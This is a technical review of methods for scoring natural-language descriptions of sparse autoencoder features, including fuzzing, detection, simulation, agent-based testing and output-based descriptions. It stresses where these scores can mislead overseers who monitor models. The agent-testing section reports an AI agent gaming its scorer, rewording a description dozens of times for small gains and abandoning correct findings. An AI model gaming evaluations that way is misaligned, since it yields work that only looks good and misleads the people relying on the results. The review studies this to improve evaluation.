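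Features from trained and random models did differ in a way the average score didn't reflect. In the trained model, features fired on a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while features in the random models continued to fire on only one or a few. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still had high-scoring descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score doesn't establish that SAEs have learned something from a trained model, not that they learn nothing from it.

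The explainer could also make a trivial feature sound sophisticated. One feature in a random, untrained model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something. An overseer who read that description would think the model represents authority.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. In one version, the team kept each direction close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. GPT-4o mini wrote and tested descriptions for 200 features of each SAE, using 50 firing and 50 random non-firing passages per feature.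 The restricted SAE's average score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE.

This is weaker evidence against the scores than it first appears. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows training to supply up to 36% of a direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²). More importantly, training could change the encoder freely, and the encoder determines where a feature fires, which is all these descriptions cover. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Paulo and colleagues had earlier tested an untrained SAE, and its median fuzzing score was 0.55, barely above that of mismatched descriptions. The scores therefore reflect whether the SAE has learned when features should fire, but provide little evidence of whether it has learned the right directions.

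That second question matters to anyone who wants to treat the features as the model's own units. Korznikov's team tried four SAE designs in a simulation with 3,200 known features of realistically varied frequency. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The team presents these results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a rejection of SAEs.

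### Answering the test without the description

Varying the model, the SAE or the settings cannot reveal a fault that every test shares. Chen looked for such faults in how the software builds its test items and found that simple rules could answer most fuzzing questions without the description or the text.

A typical stored fuzzing run for GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia has 20 passages on which the feature fires and 5 on which it doesn't. In each firing passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In each non-firing passage, it marks random tokens. The number it marks is the average number of tokens with any activation per firing passage, rounded up. Weakly active tokens therefore add to the number of marks in non-firing passages, even though they aren't marked in firing ones.

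Suppose a feature is active on four tokens in every firing passage, with activations of 10, 4, 2 and 1. The threshold is 3, so each firing passage has two marks. The average number of active tokens is four, so each non-firing passage has four marks. Anyone who answers "yes" to passages with two marks and "no" to passages with four will get every question right, whether the description is "legal text", "fruit" or blank.

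Real runs are less regular, but the difference in the number of marks is large. Across 1,001 stored runs for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, firing passages had 1.9 marks on average and non-firing passages had 3.6. Chen's rule answers "no" when a passage has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to non-firing passages, and "yes" otherwise. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 on the same items for the AI scorers, almost all of which were Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B.

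The rule has an advantage over the AI scorers because it is given the number of marks in non-firing passages, which they had no direct way to get. Chen therefore tried a new rule that uses only the marks in a run and answers "yes" when a passage has fewer than the run's highest count. It reached 0.905. Chen then fixed the new rule before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the AI scorers. Only 27 runs were available for Gemma, too few to show whether the new rule beats the AI scorers.

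The position of the marks shows just as clearly whether a feature fired in a passage. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the ninth token nearly always has a mark in firing passages and rarely has one in the others. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark scores 0.979. Delphi's current version no longer centres the passages by default, but it always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in a non-firing passage. On items that Chen built to Delphi's specification, checking only that token scores 0.978.

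Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. The reconstruction is probably right, since rerunning the fork's code produced the same marks on every item and matched the stored order of items in all 2,030 runs, but the exact version that Neuronpedia used is unknown.

### Whether the AI scorers used the shortcuts

A shortcut inflates a score only if the scorer uses it. Neither Gemini nor Llama seemed to count marks. Gemini accepted firing passages 24 percentage points less often when their central token had no mark, so it may have used the position of the marks, although such passages may simply be harder to judge. Llama's difference was only 4 points, which could be chance.

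Chen then removed the shortcuts by giving each non-firing passage the mark positions of a firing passage of the same length. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499. Llama's score, which was 0.861 when Chen ran it on the original items, changed by only 0.001, so it evidently didn't come from counting marks. Chen couldn't run the same test on Gemini 2.0 Flash because Google had shut it down. A substitute, Gemma 3 27B, scored slightly higher without the shortcuts, but a quarter of its responses were unreadable.

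Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a description only if it beats the best rule that ignores the description, and the score from a shuffled description does not. Neuronpedia's stored scores fail this standard, since their 0.838 is below that rule's 0.969. The standard is strict, because Llama falls short of the counting rule on the original items and far exceeds it on the corrected ones, though its accuracy is almost the same on both. Failing therefore reflects a fault in the test items and doesn't prove that the scorer ignored the descriptions. But someone who sees only 0.838 can't tell whether the scorer used them.

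### Simulation scores and natural text

Simulation has a different weakness, which is that a simulator can earn credit merely for telling OpenAI's top-activating texts from the random ones. Chen separates this credit from the rest with the formula

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r is the usual simulation score. The within-text correlation, r_w, measures how well the guesses follow the activations after each text's average is subtracted from both. The between-text correlation, r_b, compares those averages, giving longer texts more weight. η² is the share of the variation in the real activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the guesses.

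A rule could guess, for every token, the true average activation of the text containing it. Its guesses vary only between texts, so η̂ = 1 and the first term is zero. They match the averages perfectly, so r_b = 1 and the score is η. On 400 neurons from OpenAI's files, this rule's average score was 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator.

The rule uses the real activations that GPT-4 had to predict, so comparing their scores directly isn't fair. The rule's score is an upper limit on what anyone could get without locating the firing tokens within a text. GPT-4 scored below that limit, so its pooled score alone can't show whether it located any of them. Its within-text correlation averaged 0.143, which shows that it did, though not well.

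Chen gave scorers a fairer test, using 64-token windows from ordinary web text for 49 features of GPT-2 small. Half the windows contained a firing token at a random position, and the other half were random text. Always guessing the central token scored 0.003. The simulator Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and did better with the real description for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

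Jev scored higher, at 0.478, on Neuronpedia's 17-token passages for the same features. But a rule that always guessed the central token scored about 0.72 on those passages, so Jev's lower score on natural text is much better evidence that the descriptions help. The drop had little to do with losing the position cue. When Chen varied length and centring separately, short windows raised Jev's score by 0.084 and centring changed it by less than 0.01.

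### Published rankings

Researchers often use these scores to compare features, SAEs or explainers, and a fault that raises every score equally wouldn't change the rankings. Jev's scores for the 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and on natural text had a rank correlation of 0.73. Jev's scores correlated less strongly (0.51) with those of the rule that guesses the central token. Under criteria Chen had fixed in advance, these correlations didn't show that the position cue had distorted the ranking.

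However, the test may not be sensitive enough to rule out a distortion. Chen planted an artificial cue in the data, which raised the scores but barely changed the ranking.

Chen also re-examined the median fuzzing scores of 0.76 and 0.73 that Paulo and colleagues reported for Gemma SAEs with 131,000 and 16,000 features. The counting rule scores 0.028 lower on the larger SAE, so a scorer that used this shortcut would have narrowed the published gap, not created it. In a rerun with Llama as the scorer, removing the shortcuts changed the gap by only 0.004. However, the rerun didn't reproduce the published ranking. With the original marks, the smaller SAE scored about 0.025 higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

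### Scoring features without descriptions

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) test features without using descriptions, to distinguish bad descriptions from features with no clear meaning. In their main test, intruder detection, a judge sees four passages on which a feature fires and one on which it doesn't, and must pick the odd one out. For example, "The dog was walking in" is the intruder among "2000 kg of steel", "10 tons of wheat", "2 g of sand" and "10 days since". The judge doesn't have to describe the pattern, and random guessing is right 20% of the time.

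The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. They averaged 64%, or 78% when the passages came from the top tenth of a feature's activation range. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated with theirs at 0.83 but were somewhat lower. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged 27%, so the test needs a capable judge.

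Paulo and Belrose then compared their own accuracy on each feature with the AI's scores on several tests:

| AI test | Uses a description? | Correlation with human intruder detection |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection | No | 0.75 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |

Example embedding is a test that takes less compute. A small model converts passages into lists of numbers, and the test checks whether passages on which the feature fires resemble one another more than they resemble other passages.

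The fuzzing result is reassuring in that high scores tend to go to features whose pattern people can recognise. But the people in this comparison never saw a description, which suggests that much of a fuzzing score depends on the feature rather than the wording of its description. A score of 0.9 is probably better evidence for an overseer that the feature is coherent than that each word of its label is right.

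Together, the tests can help locate a problem. If judges easily spot the intruder but the description scores badly in fuzzing, the description probably needs rewriting. If both scores are low, there may be no clear pattern to describe, or at least none visible in 32-token passages.

The human results come from only two people, who had also designed the test. A separate comparison between two human judges gave a correlation of 0.87, but it covered just 40 features with three to five questions each. The software marks the tokens that activate the feature in four passages and random tokens in the intruder, so a judge might sometimes spot the intruder because its marks look haphazard, without understanding what the other passages have in common.

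### Controls for a reported score

Most of the controls that would make a score interpretable are cheap compared with training an SAE:

- The score of shuffled descriptions on the same items. This roughly doubles the scoring cost, which for fuzzing with Llama 3.1 70B means about another $676 per 100,000 features.
- The best score that a rule can reach from the construction of the items alone. This needs no AI scorer. Better still, the software can give non-firing passages the same pattern of marks as firing ones, so that rules based on marks score 0.5.
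- The score of the same pipeline on a randomised model, and on an SAE with a frozen random encoder. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single graphics processor for each SAE they trained.
- The explainer, the scorer and the way the passages were chosen, which should be the same for every SAE in a comparison.
- The two halves of balanced accuracy. Llama's 0.861 in Chen's rerun combined about 97% of non-firing passages correctly rejected with about 75% of firing ones accepted, so its main error was to miss cases that belonged.
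- For simulation, the within-text correlation, measured on windows cut at random positions. The model must also receive its usual start-of-text marker, because without it the activations that Chen recomputed had a correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's, against 0.98 with it.
- A description-free score for the same feature, such as intruder detection.

Even with all of these, a score does not measure a feature's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues propose a separate intervention score for that. The test is also only as demanding as the non-firing passages it uses. Because most SAE features fire on less than 0.1% of text, random passages rarely include hard negatives, which resemble the firing passages but do not activate the feature.

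## Detecting descriptions that are too broad

Random test passages rarely reveal that a description is too broad. In the worked example, where a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 passages, "legal text" also fits 410 passages on which the feature is off, but a random test would include only a few of them. Researchers have therefore chosen harder test passages and given an AI tools to test and revise its own descriptions. Both methods tend to produce narrower descriptions, which are better only if the feature has a narrow meaning.

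### Similar passages that leave the feature off

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose negative sentences that are similar to the ones that activate the feature but don't activate it themselves. Suppose a feature described as "legal text" fires on "The supplier shall indemnify the buyer against all losses". A random negative might come from a recipe, which almost any description would exclude. A close negative might be "The supplier shall deliver the goods to the buyer within thirty days". That sentence is also legal text, so a scorer who relies on the description will wrongly predict that the feature fires on it.

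The choice of negatives can reverse the ranking of two descriptions. With all 9,900 non-firing passages as negatives, "legal text" has a balanced accuracy of 0.93 and "indemnity clauses" has 0.88. If the tester uses only the 410 legal passages on which the feature is off, "legal text" matches 90% of the firing passages but also all 410 negatives, so its score falls to 0.45. "Indemnity clauses" matches 76% of the firing passages and only 4 of the negatives, so its score stays near 0.88.

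"Indemnity clauses" can outscore "legal text" even when only some of the negatives are hard. If a share h of the negatives are legal passages and the rest are not, "legal text" scores (0.90 + 1 − h)/2 and "indemnity clauses" scores about (0.76 + 1 − 0.01h)/2. The two scores are equal when h is about 0.14, so "indemnity clauses" scores higher if at least 15 of every 100 negatives are legal passages.

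F1 ranks the descriptions correctly with or without the easy negatives. It stays at 0.30 for "legal text" and 0.84 for "indemnity clauses" because neither description matches any non-legal passage. A test on 510 well-chosen passages can therefore find the same errors as a test on all 10,000.

A score from hard negatives alone can also mislead. The description "legal text" scores 0.45, which looks worse than guessing, but it is informative in ordinary text, where the feature fires on 18% of legal passages and only 1% of passages overall. The low score means only that the description can't separate passages where the feature fires from their close neighbours.

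Searching by similarity can also miss errors, because it starts from the passages on which the feature fires. If the feature fires on indemnity clauses, the description "promises" is too broad because it also fits wedding vows. But vows don't look much like indemnity clauses, so they might never turn up among the negatives. Huang and colleagues used a method that catches different errors. They started from the description and had a model write phrases that fit it, which would probably have produced some wedding vows in this case.

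A follow-up paper, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested features that supposedly stand for reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't. But text that contains reasoning also tends to contain stock phrases, so a feature found this way may respond to the phrases alone. When the team inserted a few tokens from such phrases into other text, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features became active. The team also had a language model write counterexamples. An overseer who used one of these features to tell whether a model was reasoning might only be detecting those phrases.

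### Descriptions with several parts

When a feature has several meanings, a single phrase either describes one and misses the rest, or covers them all along with much that the feature doesn't represent. Ma and colleagues therefore use a structured format that divides each description into separate components.

The legal example shows why this can help. "Indemnity clauses" misses 14 firing passages that "legal text" catches. Suppose that all 14 contain guarantees, in which one party promises to pay another's debts, and that 20 passages in the whole set contain guarantees but no indemnity clause. A description with two components then does better than either single phrase:

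| Description | Passages that fit | Of these, firing | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal text" | 500 | 90 | 18% | 90% | 0.45 |
| "Indemnity clauses" | 80 | 76 | 95% | 76% | 0.88 |
| "Indemnity clauses; guarantees" | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% | 0.94 |

A tester can also check each component separately and, if "guarantees" fails, drop it without rewriting the whole description. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) likewise gives several descriptions to a feature that appears to have several meanings.

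Ma and colleagues also changed how an explainer revises a description. OpenAI's method had GPT-4 rewrite a description after seeing counterexamples, while theirs uses a tree search, which develops several revisions in parallel and can drop the ones that fail. For instance, "legal text" might be revised to "contracts" in one branch and "promises to cover losses" in another. If the feature stays off for contracts about delivery dates, the search can drop the first branch and split the second into indemnity clauses and guarantees. With a single chain of rewrites, an early bad revision to "contracts" could affect every later version.

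Ma and colleagues report that the structured format and the tree search both improved the descriptions. The similar negatives improved the test rather than the descriptions, and exposed biases in existing methods. McCann describes the main bias as one towards recall, the same bias that favours the description "legal text" when the negatives are random.

### One description for many features

A description can fit its feature well and still fail to identify it, because it may fit other features equally well. McCann calls this descriptive collision, and measures it by how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. For N features, where nₐ of them share the label a, the information is

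I = log₂N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂nₐ

with the sum running over all the different labels. The unit is the bit, and each bit halves the number of candidates. The first term is the number of bits needed to single out one feature, and the second is the average number still missing once someone has read the label.

Identifying one of McCann's 722 hand-labelled features takes 9.5 bits of information. A label that belongs to only one feature provides all 9.5 bits, while "plural nouns" provides only 2.8 because it leaves 101 candidates. On average, the labels provided 6.65 bits, or 70% of what was needed. The share was 81% for Pythia 70M features and 62% for Gemma 2 2B features, largely because the experts had labelled more Gemma features with similar meanings.

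The experts used only 235 different labels for the 722 features, and the ten most common labels covered 39% of the features. Someone who picked a feature at random and searched for its exact label would get more than 20 results on average, based on McCann's counts for the most common labels. Of the 106 labels that occurred more than once, 60 belonged to features in at least two places in a model. Of the experts' 70 side notes, 39 contained qualifications such as "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". A search tool that stores only the label loses these qualifications.

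An overseer searching for a feature to monitor may find five labeled "strategic manipulation". If the overseer watches only one, the other four may be active even when that one is not. Similarly, McCann argues that the claim "the model uses a plural-noun feature" should be read as "the model uses one of the features with this label".

The measure is rough. It counts only identical wording, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels, which makes collision look rarer than it is. Pooling two models and many layers makes it look more common. Some of the overlap may also be harmless, since a model can represent the same concept in several layers. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often, but hasn't measured it. Those labels are often longer, so exact repeats may be less common even when the meanings are just as close.

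Detection scores can't reveal the problem because each test involves only one feature. If two features fire on the same test passages and have the same description, they get the same score, however high. McCann proposes two corrections. The one that needs less compute divides a description's detection score by the number of features that share it, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. This penalty is crude because it lowers the score of a correct description just because many features share it, and an explainer could avoid it by adding a word to the description.

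Discrimination scoring is the better proposal. For each feature, the tester finds its neighbours, the other features that most often fire on the same texts. The tester pairs a passage on which only the original feature fires with one on which only a neighbour fires. A judge reads the description of the original feature and estimates how likely that feature is to fire on each passage. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher estimate to the passage on which the original feature fires. If the original feature fires on indemnity clauses and its neighbour fires on warranties, the description "legal text" fits both and scores about 0.5.

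McCann suggests using eight neighbours and four pairs of passages for each, so a judge assesses 64 passages per feature. McCann hasn't yet tried the method with an AI judge, and the method's results could change with the definition of a neighbour.

### Agents that write their own tests

Instead of searching existing text for hard passages, an AI can write them. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 investigates one feature at a time. It reads the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four descriptions. For each description, it writes a text that should activate the feature, runs the text through the model under study and checks the result. It can then accept, reject or refine the description, or keep it for now and write another text to find out why the last one failed. If it accepts several descriptions that don't overlap, the final description lists them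 as separate meanings.

In one case, Neuronpedia's description was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". In another case, the description was about locks and synchronisation in computer code. The agent confirmed that the feature fired on such code in several programming languages and did not fire on "He turned the lock on the door."

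Han and colleagues compared the agent with Neuronpedia's one-pass method on 120 features from three open models, with GPT-5 writing the descriptions for both. Generative accuracy measures whether new text written from the description activates the feature. Predictive accuracy measures how well the description predicts activations on text held back for the test. The scores below are averages over four layers of each model:

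| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The large gain in generative accuracy is partly to be expected, because the agent writes texts that should activate the feature and keeps the descriptions that work. Generative accuracy is also like precision in that it doesn't penalise a description for being too narrow. If a feature fired on every negative contraction, the description "can't" would still produce text that activates it every time. Predictive accuracy can show what a description misses, but it improved much less, and in one layer of Qwen3-4b it didn't improve at all.

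Parkhamchuk and Payne found no gain in a similar project described on LessWrong. They first checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 features from Gemma-2-2B by hand and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, two were false, and three were hard to read. The other seven described the feature's inputs, although its effect on the output explained it better.

They then built an agent that could test a description by writing four kinds of text: examples that should activate the feature, examples that should not, matched pairs that differ in one respect, and edge cases where the description might fail. One feature seemed to be about video, but it did not activate on the agent's sentences about music videos. It turned out to be about recorded evidence.

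On 27 features, the agent's descriptions averaged 81.6% over three automatic tests, against 83.8% for Delphi's. Descriptions by human experts, who could test their own prompts and steer the model, averaged only 67.6%. The experts' descriptions scored 58% on detection, not far above chance.

The experts' low scores reflect the tests as much as their descriptions. Parkhamchuk and Payne had asked for descriptions that covered edge cases and set clear limits, and the AI scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, seems to have struggled to apply them. One expert wrote that a feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". That description scored 59% in detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. A stronger scorer might have handled the qualifications better. In Paulo and colleagues' sample, by contrast, human descriptions matched the automatic ones in detection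 and fuzzing.

The agent learned to game the same scorer. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature, then reworded its description 45 times for a 2% gain without investigating further. In other runs, it found the right answer midway and then replaced it with a worse one. It also lost track of early findings in long runs, though less often once it could save notes and reread them before answering. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both the agent and Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that every approach they tried drifted towards gaming the score.

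Differences in tests and models help reconcile the two projects' results. Han and colleagues found their largest gains on a test that rewards narrow descriptions. Parkhamchuk and Payne used a smaller model and evaluated descriptions with detection and fuzzing, which reward narrowing very little if the negatives are random. Reading the descriptions side by side, they thought the agent's were usually shorter and clearer than Delphi's and, when correct, better for a human reader.

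The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. EleutherAI's estimate for its one-pass method, with an older model, works out to about $0.0009 per feature. Running the agent on all 16,384 features of a small SAE would cost roughly $6,400 to $28,000, so investigations like this make most sense for the few features an overseer intends to act on.

### Filtering out vague descriptions

*SAEVerbalizer* trains a model to describe features directly, without a separate investigation. The method adds a feature's direction to the model's own activations, and the model learns to write a description without seeing any passages. Because the model learns from existing descriptions on Neuronpedia, it could easily learn their vagueness too.

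To prevent this, an AI judge first rates each description and the passages behind it. It checks whether the passages share a coherent pattern, whether the description is specific, and how consistently the passages support it. Only descriptions that meet a set standard go into the training data, which contains up to 48,000 examples for one SAE.

This filter should remove labels such as "important words", but it may miss a description that is specific but still too broad. For example, if the passages that activate a feature most strongly are all indemnity clauses, they share a clear pattern and all fit the description "legal text". The judge would need to see legal passages that don't activate the feature to notice that this description is too broad.

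The best version of the model agreed with Neuronpedia's descriptions for 52.3% of new features that met the training standard. Agreement was 56.1% under a stricter standard and 80.5% for a group of features that the SAE's training had prioritised. Agreement doesn't show that either description is correct. For a feature that always responded most strongly to the word "forever", Neuronpedia gave the description "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the model wrote "forever". The narrower description may well be better, but a judge who checks only for agreement could count it as a mistake.

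### When a broad description is right

All of these methods favour precise descriptions, and some features don't have one. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted their 27 features by the share of each feature's total activation that came from a single token. Where one token accounted for at least half, the best description by any method averaged 91.6%. Where no token accounted for even a tenth, the best averaged 76.7%. This could mean that the second group has no simple meaning, or equally that the scorer handles complicated descriptions badly. Each group had only five features.

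A description can also come out too narrow because the tester looked only at strong activations. Suppose the feature in the legal example also fires weakly on 300 of the 410 legal passages that the tester counted as negatives. With weak activations included, the feature fires on 400 passages, so "legal text" has a precision of 78% and a recall of 97.5%, while the recall of "indemnity clauses" is at most 20%. The broad description therefore fits the feature as a whole better than the narrow one, which describes only its strongest activations. Such cases may be common, because Parkhamchuk and Payne found that weaker activations made up more than 98% of the total and looked much noisier than the strongest ones.

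A feature that stays off on a text matching its description doesn't always count against the description either. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to absorption, in which a specialised feature fires in place of a broader one on some inputs. A feature for mathematics might stay off in a passage about algebra because an algebra feature fires instead. An agent would record the passage as a counterexample and might settle on "mathematics except algebra". That description would predict the activations correctly, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat algebra as mathematics. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for such gaps by checking whether features fire on newly written texts that resemble the ones known to activate them. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite it as finding that most interpretable features do this poorly.

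For some features the most accurate description is "unclear", but current scoring gives an explainer no reason to write it. A scorer given "unclear" can only guess and gets about 0.5, while a description of even a weak pattern will usually score slightly higher. SAEVerbalizer's training data excludes features without a coherent pattern, so it probably contains few examples of when to decline, which may strengthen the tendency to describe every feature. Yet Kim and colleagues' experts thought that about half of the features they studied lacked an adequate description, mostly because the passages had nothing in common. Overseers would lose little if those features had no label, and they would be less likely to act on a meaning that isn't there.

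## Describing what a feature does to the output

A feature that fires on a topic doesn't necessarily make the model write about that topic. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes the concept of war in the model's output, in phrases such as "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". Someone who knew only what the feature fires on, or only what it promotes, would misjudge it.

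To detect a behaviour, an overseer mainly needs to know what makes a feature fire, because the firing is the evidence. An overseer who used this feature to detect violent content because it promotes "war" would get false alarms from articles about takeover bids. Preventing a behaviour requires knowing what the feature changes in the output. If a company switched this feature off to stop its model discussing business rivals, the model would probably still discuss them but use the word "war" less.

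Most public descriptions cover only the inputs. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, Parkhamchuk and Payne point out that finding the features best explained by their output requires a list of the tokens they promote, which Delphi doesn't examine.

### Descriptions from output tokens

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe features from these scores in two ways. The first, VocabProj, converts a feature's direction d straight into logits:

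w = W · LayerNorm(d)

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into logits, and LayerNorm is the rescaling it applies just before. Multiplying the rescaled feature vector by W gives w, which has one number per token. GPT-4o mini then receives the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest, and describes their common theme. Computing w takes a single matrix multiplication, but it leaves out whatever the model's later layers do with the feature, and the method works worse for features in early layers.

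The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages, once normally and once with the feature held at a high value. It averages the change in each token's logit, and GPT-4o mini describes the tokens whose logits changed most. For Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj needs about 140 times less compute than collecting activating passages, and TokenChange about 390 times less.

The team tested each description in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. This test is lenient because the description "legal text" could pass even if the feature fires only on indemnity clauses, as long as one of the five sentences contained such a clause.

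For the output test, the model continued three open prompts, such as "I think", at four steering settings. The team did the same with two random features, and GPT-4o mini had to pick the set of texts that matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed:

| Description based on | Gemma 2 SAE features, input | Gemma 2 SAE features, output | Llama 3.1 neurons, input | Llama 3.1 neurons, output |
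|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three, from the raw data | 66.6 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| All three descriptions joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

Combining the sources helped for the Gemma features. When GPT-4o mini received all the raw data at once, its descriptions beat the best single method by 10 points on inputs and 8 on outputs. For the Llama neurons, combining them gained almost nothing on inputs and did slightly worse than VocabProj on outputs.

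Output-based descriptions don't always do better on the output test. On one set of Llama SAE features, descriptions from activating passages passed it 71.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for VocabProj and 72.0% for TokenChange. When six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma features, their ratings broadly matched the main pattern, although VocabProj did a little worse on outputs than expected from the automatic test.

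Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. In 41 cases they were similar. In 23 they covered different but complementary aspects, in another 23 the output-based one was a more general version of the other, and in 13 they had no clear relation.

Output-based descriptions can also cover features with no known activating text. In some Gemma SAEs, up to 29% of features never fired on the passages Neuronpedia used. The team tested 1,850 of these "dead" features with prompts written from the tokens they promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the tested features in the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to), but only 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. A feature that stays off in a large sample of text may therefore still activate in use.

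The team gave GPT-4o mini the promoted and suppressed tokens together and didn't distinguish between them when judging descriptions. This weakness matters a great deal for prevention, because a feature described as "violent threats" might make threats less likely, and switching it off would then increase them.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues had earlier proposed a score for descriptions of this kind. It measures how much easier a description becomes to guess after reading text that the model wrote under steering:

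S = average of log p(z | steered text) − average of log p(z | ordinary text)

Here z is the description, and p is the probability a scorer model assigns to it after reading the text. If the scorer gives "words about reputation" a probability of 0.001 after ordinary text and 0.008 after steered text, the score is ln 8, or about 2.1. A score of 0 means steering didn't make the description any easier to guess.

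A strong enough push can make almost any feature easy to describe. If a feature makes the model write "the" forever, then "writes 'the'" is a perfect description, but it reveals little about what the feature normally does. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities p and the steered ones q:

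D = Σ p ln(p/q)

D is zero if steering changes nothing. If steering raises "war" from 1% to 10% and shrinks all other probabilities in proportion, D is about 0.07. Gur-Arieh and colleagues set their steering to reach D values of 0.25 and 0.5, which by this formula would mean raising "war" to about 26% and 42%.

In Gemma 2 9B, descriptions of real SAE features scored higher than mismatched descriptions and descriptions of features from an untrained SAE, so the score depends on content. The score had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. For instance, one feature made the model write words about reputation, but its inputs had no simple pattern and its detection score was only 0.6.

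That correlation compares two descriptions of each feature, one written from its inputs and scored by fuzzing, and one written from its effects. It suggests that features with confusing inputs often have describable effects, but it doesn't show that a good input description predicts effects badly.

### Four measures of fit

A single score can't tell an overseer what is wrong with a bad description. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four, each between 0 and 1:

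| Measure | What it compares | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Activations on texts that an AI writes from the description, against random natural texts | The description is wrong, or too imprecise to produce activating text |
| Responsiveness | Activations on natural texts that express the concept, against natural texts that don't | The feature responds no more to the concept than to other things |
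| Purity | How far the strongest activations are confined to texts that express the concept | The feature also fires on other things |
| Faithfulness | How often the concept appears in the output when the feature is changed, against when it is off | Changing the feature doesn't produce the concept |

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula, |2P − 1|. To find P, the software pairs every text that expresses the concept with every text that doesn't, and counts the share of pairs in which the text with the concept has the higher activation. If activations are unrelated to the concept, P is 0.5 and the measure is 0. Because of the absolute value, a neuron whose activation reliably drops when the concept appears also gets a high score.

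For responsiveness and purity, GPT-4o mini rates natural texts as expressing the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the software drops the middle group. Purity is then the average precision:

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ

The sum runs over activation thresholds from high to low, with rⱼ the recall and pⱼ the precision at threshold j. Responsiveness and purity can differ widely on the same texts. Suppose 2 of 102 texts express the concept, and three unrelated texts activate the feature more strongly than either. Each of the two activates the feature more strongly than 97 of the 100 unrelated texts, so responsiveness is 2 × 0.97 − 1 = 0.94. But precision is 1/4 when the threshold reaches the first of the two and 2/5 when it reaches the second, so purity is about 0.33. An overseer who reads only the texts that activate the feature most strongly would mostly see false alarms.

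Faithfulness is the largest gain from steering as a share of the possible gain:

max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept with the feature set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any steering strength. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the feature set to zero and 40% at the most effective steering strength, faithfulness is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33.

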